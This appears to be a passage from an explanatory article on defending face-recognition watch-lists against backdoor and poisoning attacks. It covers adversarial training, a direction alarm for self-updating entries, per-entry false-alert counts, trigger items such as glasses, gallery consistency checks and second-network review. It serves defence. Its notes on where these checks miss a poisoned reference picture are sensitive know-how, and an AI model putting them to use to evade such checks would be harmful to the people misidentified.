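At first the defence worked, and the average similarity between people wearing FIBA's pattern fell, though ordinary accuracy also fell slightly. As training continued, the similarity rose again and ordinary accuracy dropped rapidly. Chen and colleagues suspect that the network had relied on a few small parts of the face to tell people apart, and that the defence disrupted this without giving it a better method. A network that can no longer tell ordinary faces apart also can't separate people wearing the pattern.

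The test covered only one network, so the result doesn't prove that every network must lose accuracy to gain protection. The training may also have been a poor match for the attack, because it used small changes added to the picture, whereas FIBA replaces the area around the eyes. Training with large patches over the eyes might work better, although it would force the network to recognise people from the rest of the face.

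### Checking entries that update automatically

An entry that was clean at the last audit can become poisoned if the system adds new pictures by itself. If c is the centre of the stored embeddings and x₁ and x₂ are two new ones, the direction alarm that Lovisotto and colleagues propose computes

cos(c − x₁, c − x₂)

A value close to 1 is a sign of an attack.

One earlier method stopped updates when the centre moved too far, but this could also block someone who had grown a moustache, because pictures with facial hair form a separate group. Another watched for an increase in rejections of the legitimate user, but this attack hardly increases them.

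The direction alarm has a similar trade-off. Making it more sensitive stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate updates. Glasses cause the most trouble. Lovisotto and colleagues suggest this is because sunglasses are less common in the training data than differences in age or pose.

The alarm also needs adjusting for each network. When its setting was chosen on one network, VGG16, and used on another, ResNet-50, the alarm wrongly rejected about 14% of legitimate updates overall and 27% of those with glasses. Most settings transferred better between the other networks.

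More simply, a watch-list operator could keep the embedding of each entry's original picture and measure how far the entry has moved from it at every audit. Staff could then look at the entries that have moved furthest. This wouldn't reveal whether a change was malicious, but it would narrow the search.

### Watching for patterns in alerts

Audits are periodic, and a trigger that the auditor didn't test may first appear in a live alert. Monitoring alerts doesn't require guessing the trigger in advance, because the person wearing it shows it to the camera. The checks below are inferred from how the attack works, except where a study is named. No published study has tested any of them against a poisoned watch-list.

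The simplest check is to count confirmed false alerts for each entry. If the 13 in London's log had been spread at random over 18,000 entries, the chance that any two shared an entry would have been about 0.4%. A second false alert on the same entry is therefore a good reason to examine its reference picture. It doesn't prove tampering, because some untampered entries are "lambs", people whom the system easily confuses with others. After a third false alert, staff could suspend the entry until they had replaced the picture.

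A backdoor can spread its false alerts over many entries that show the trigger, so staff should also record what each wrongly matched person was wearing. Suppose 1 in 1,000 passers-by wears green glasses and two of the 13 false alerts involve them. If glasses had no effect on matching, the chance of at least two would be about 1 in 13,000. Before blaming a backdoor, staff should check whether the reference pictures show the same item, and test a few volunteers with and without it.

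If a search matches one of several gallery pictures of a listed person, the operator can check whether the others support the match. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) trains a classifier on how highly these other pictures rank. Several should rank near the top if the passer-by is the listed person, but if the passer-by isn't in the gallery, one picture may come first by chance while the rest fall far down the list. The method was similarly accurate across demographic groups, but it seems to work only with networks trained with newer margin-based losses.

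Researchers designed the check against a listed person's other photographs for ordinary errors, but it should often reveal a poisoned entry too. If the trigger is a pair of green glasses, a stranger wearing them would match the one picture that shows the glasses and not the others. The check doesn't help if all the pictures show the glasses.

An operator can also send both pictures from each alert to a second network from an unrelated supplier. This should expose most backdoors but may miss a doctored reference picture. Requiring both networks to match before raising an alert would miss more listed people. If each network recognised 90% of them and the networks' errors were independent, both would recognise only 81%. The operator can avoid this loss by keeping the first network's alert and reviewing it more closely when the second network disagrees.
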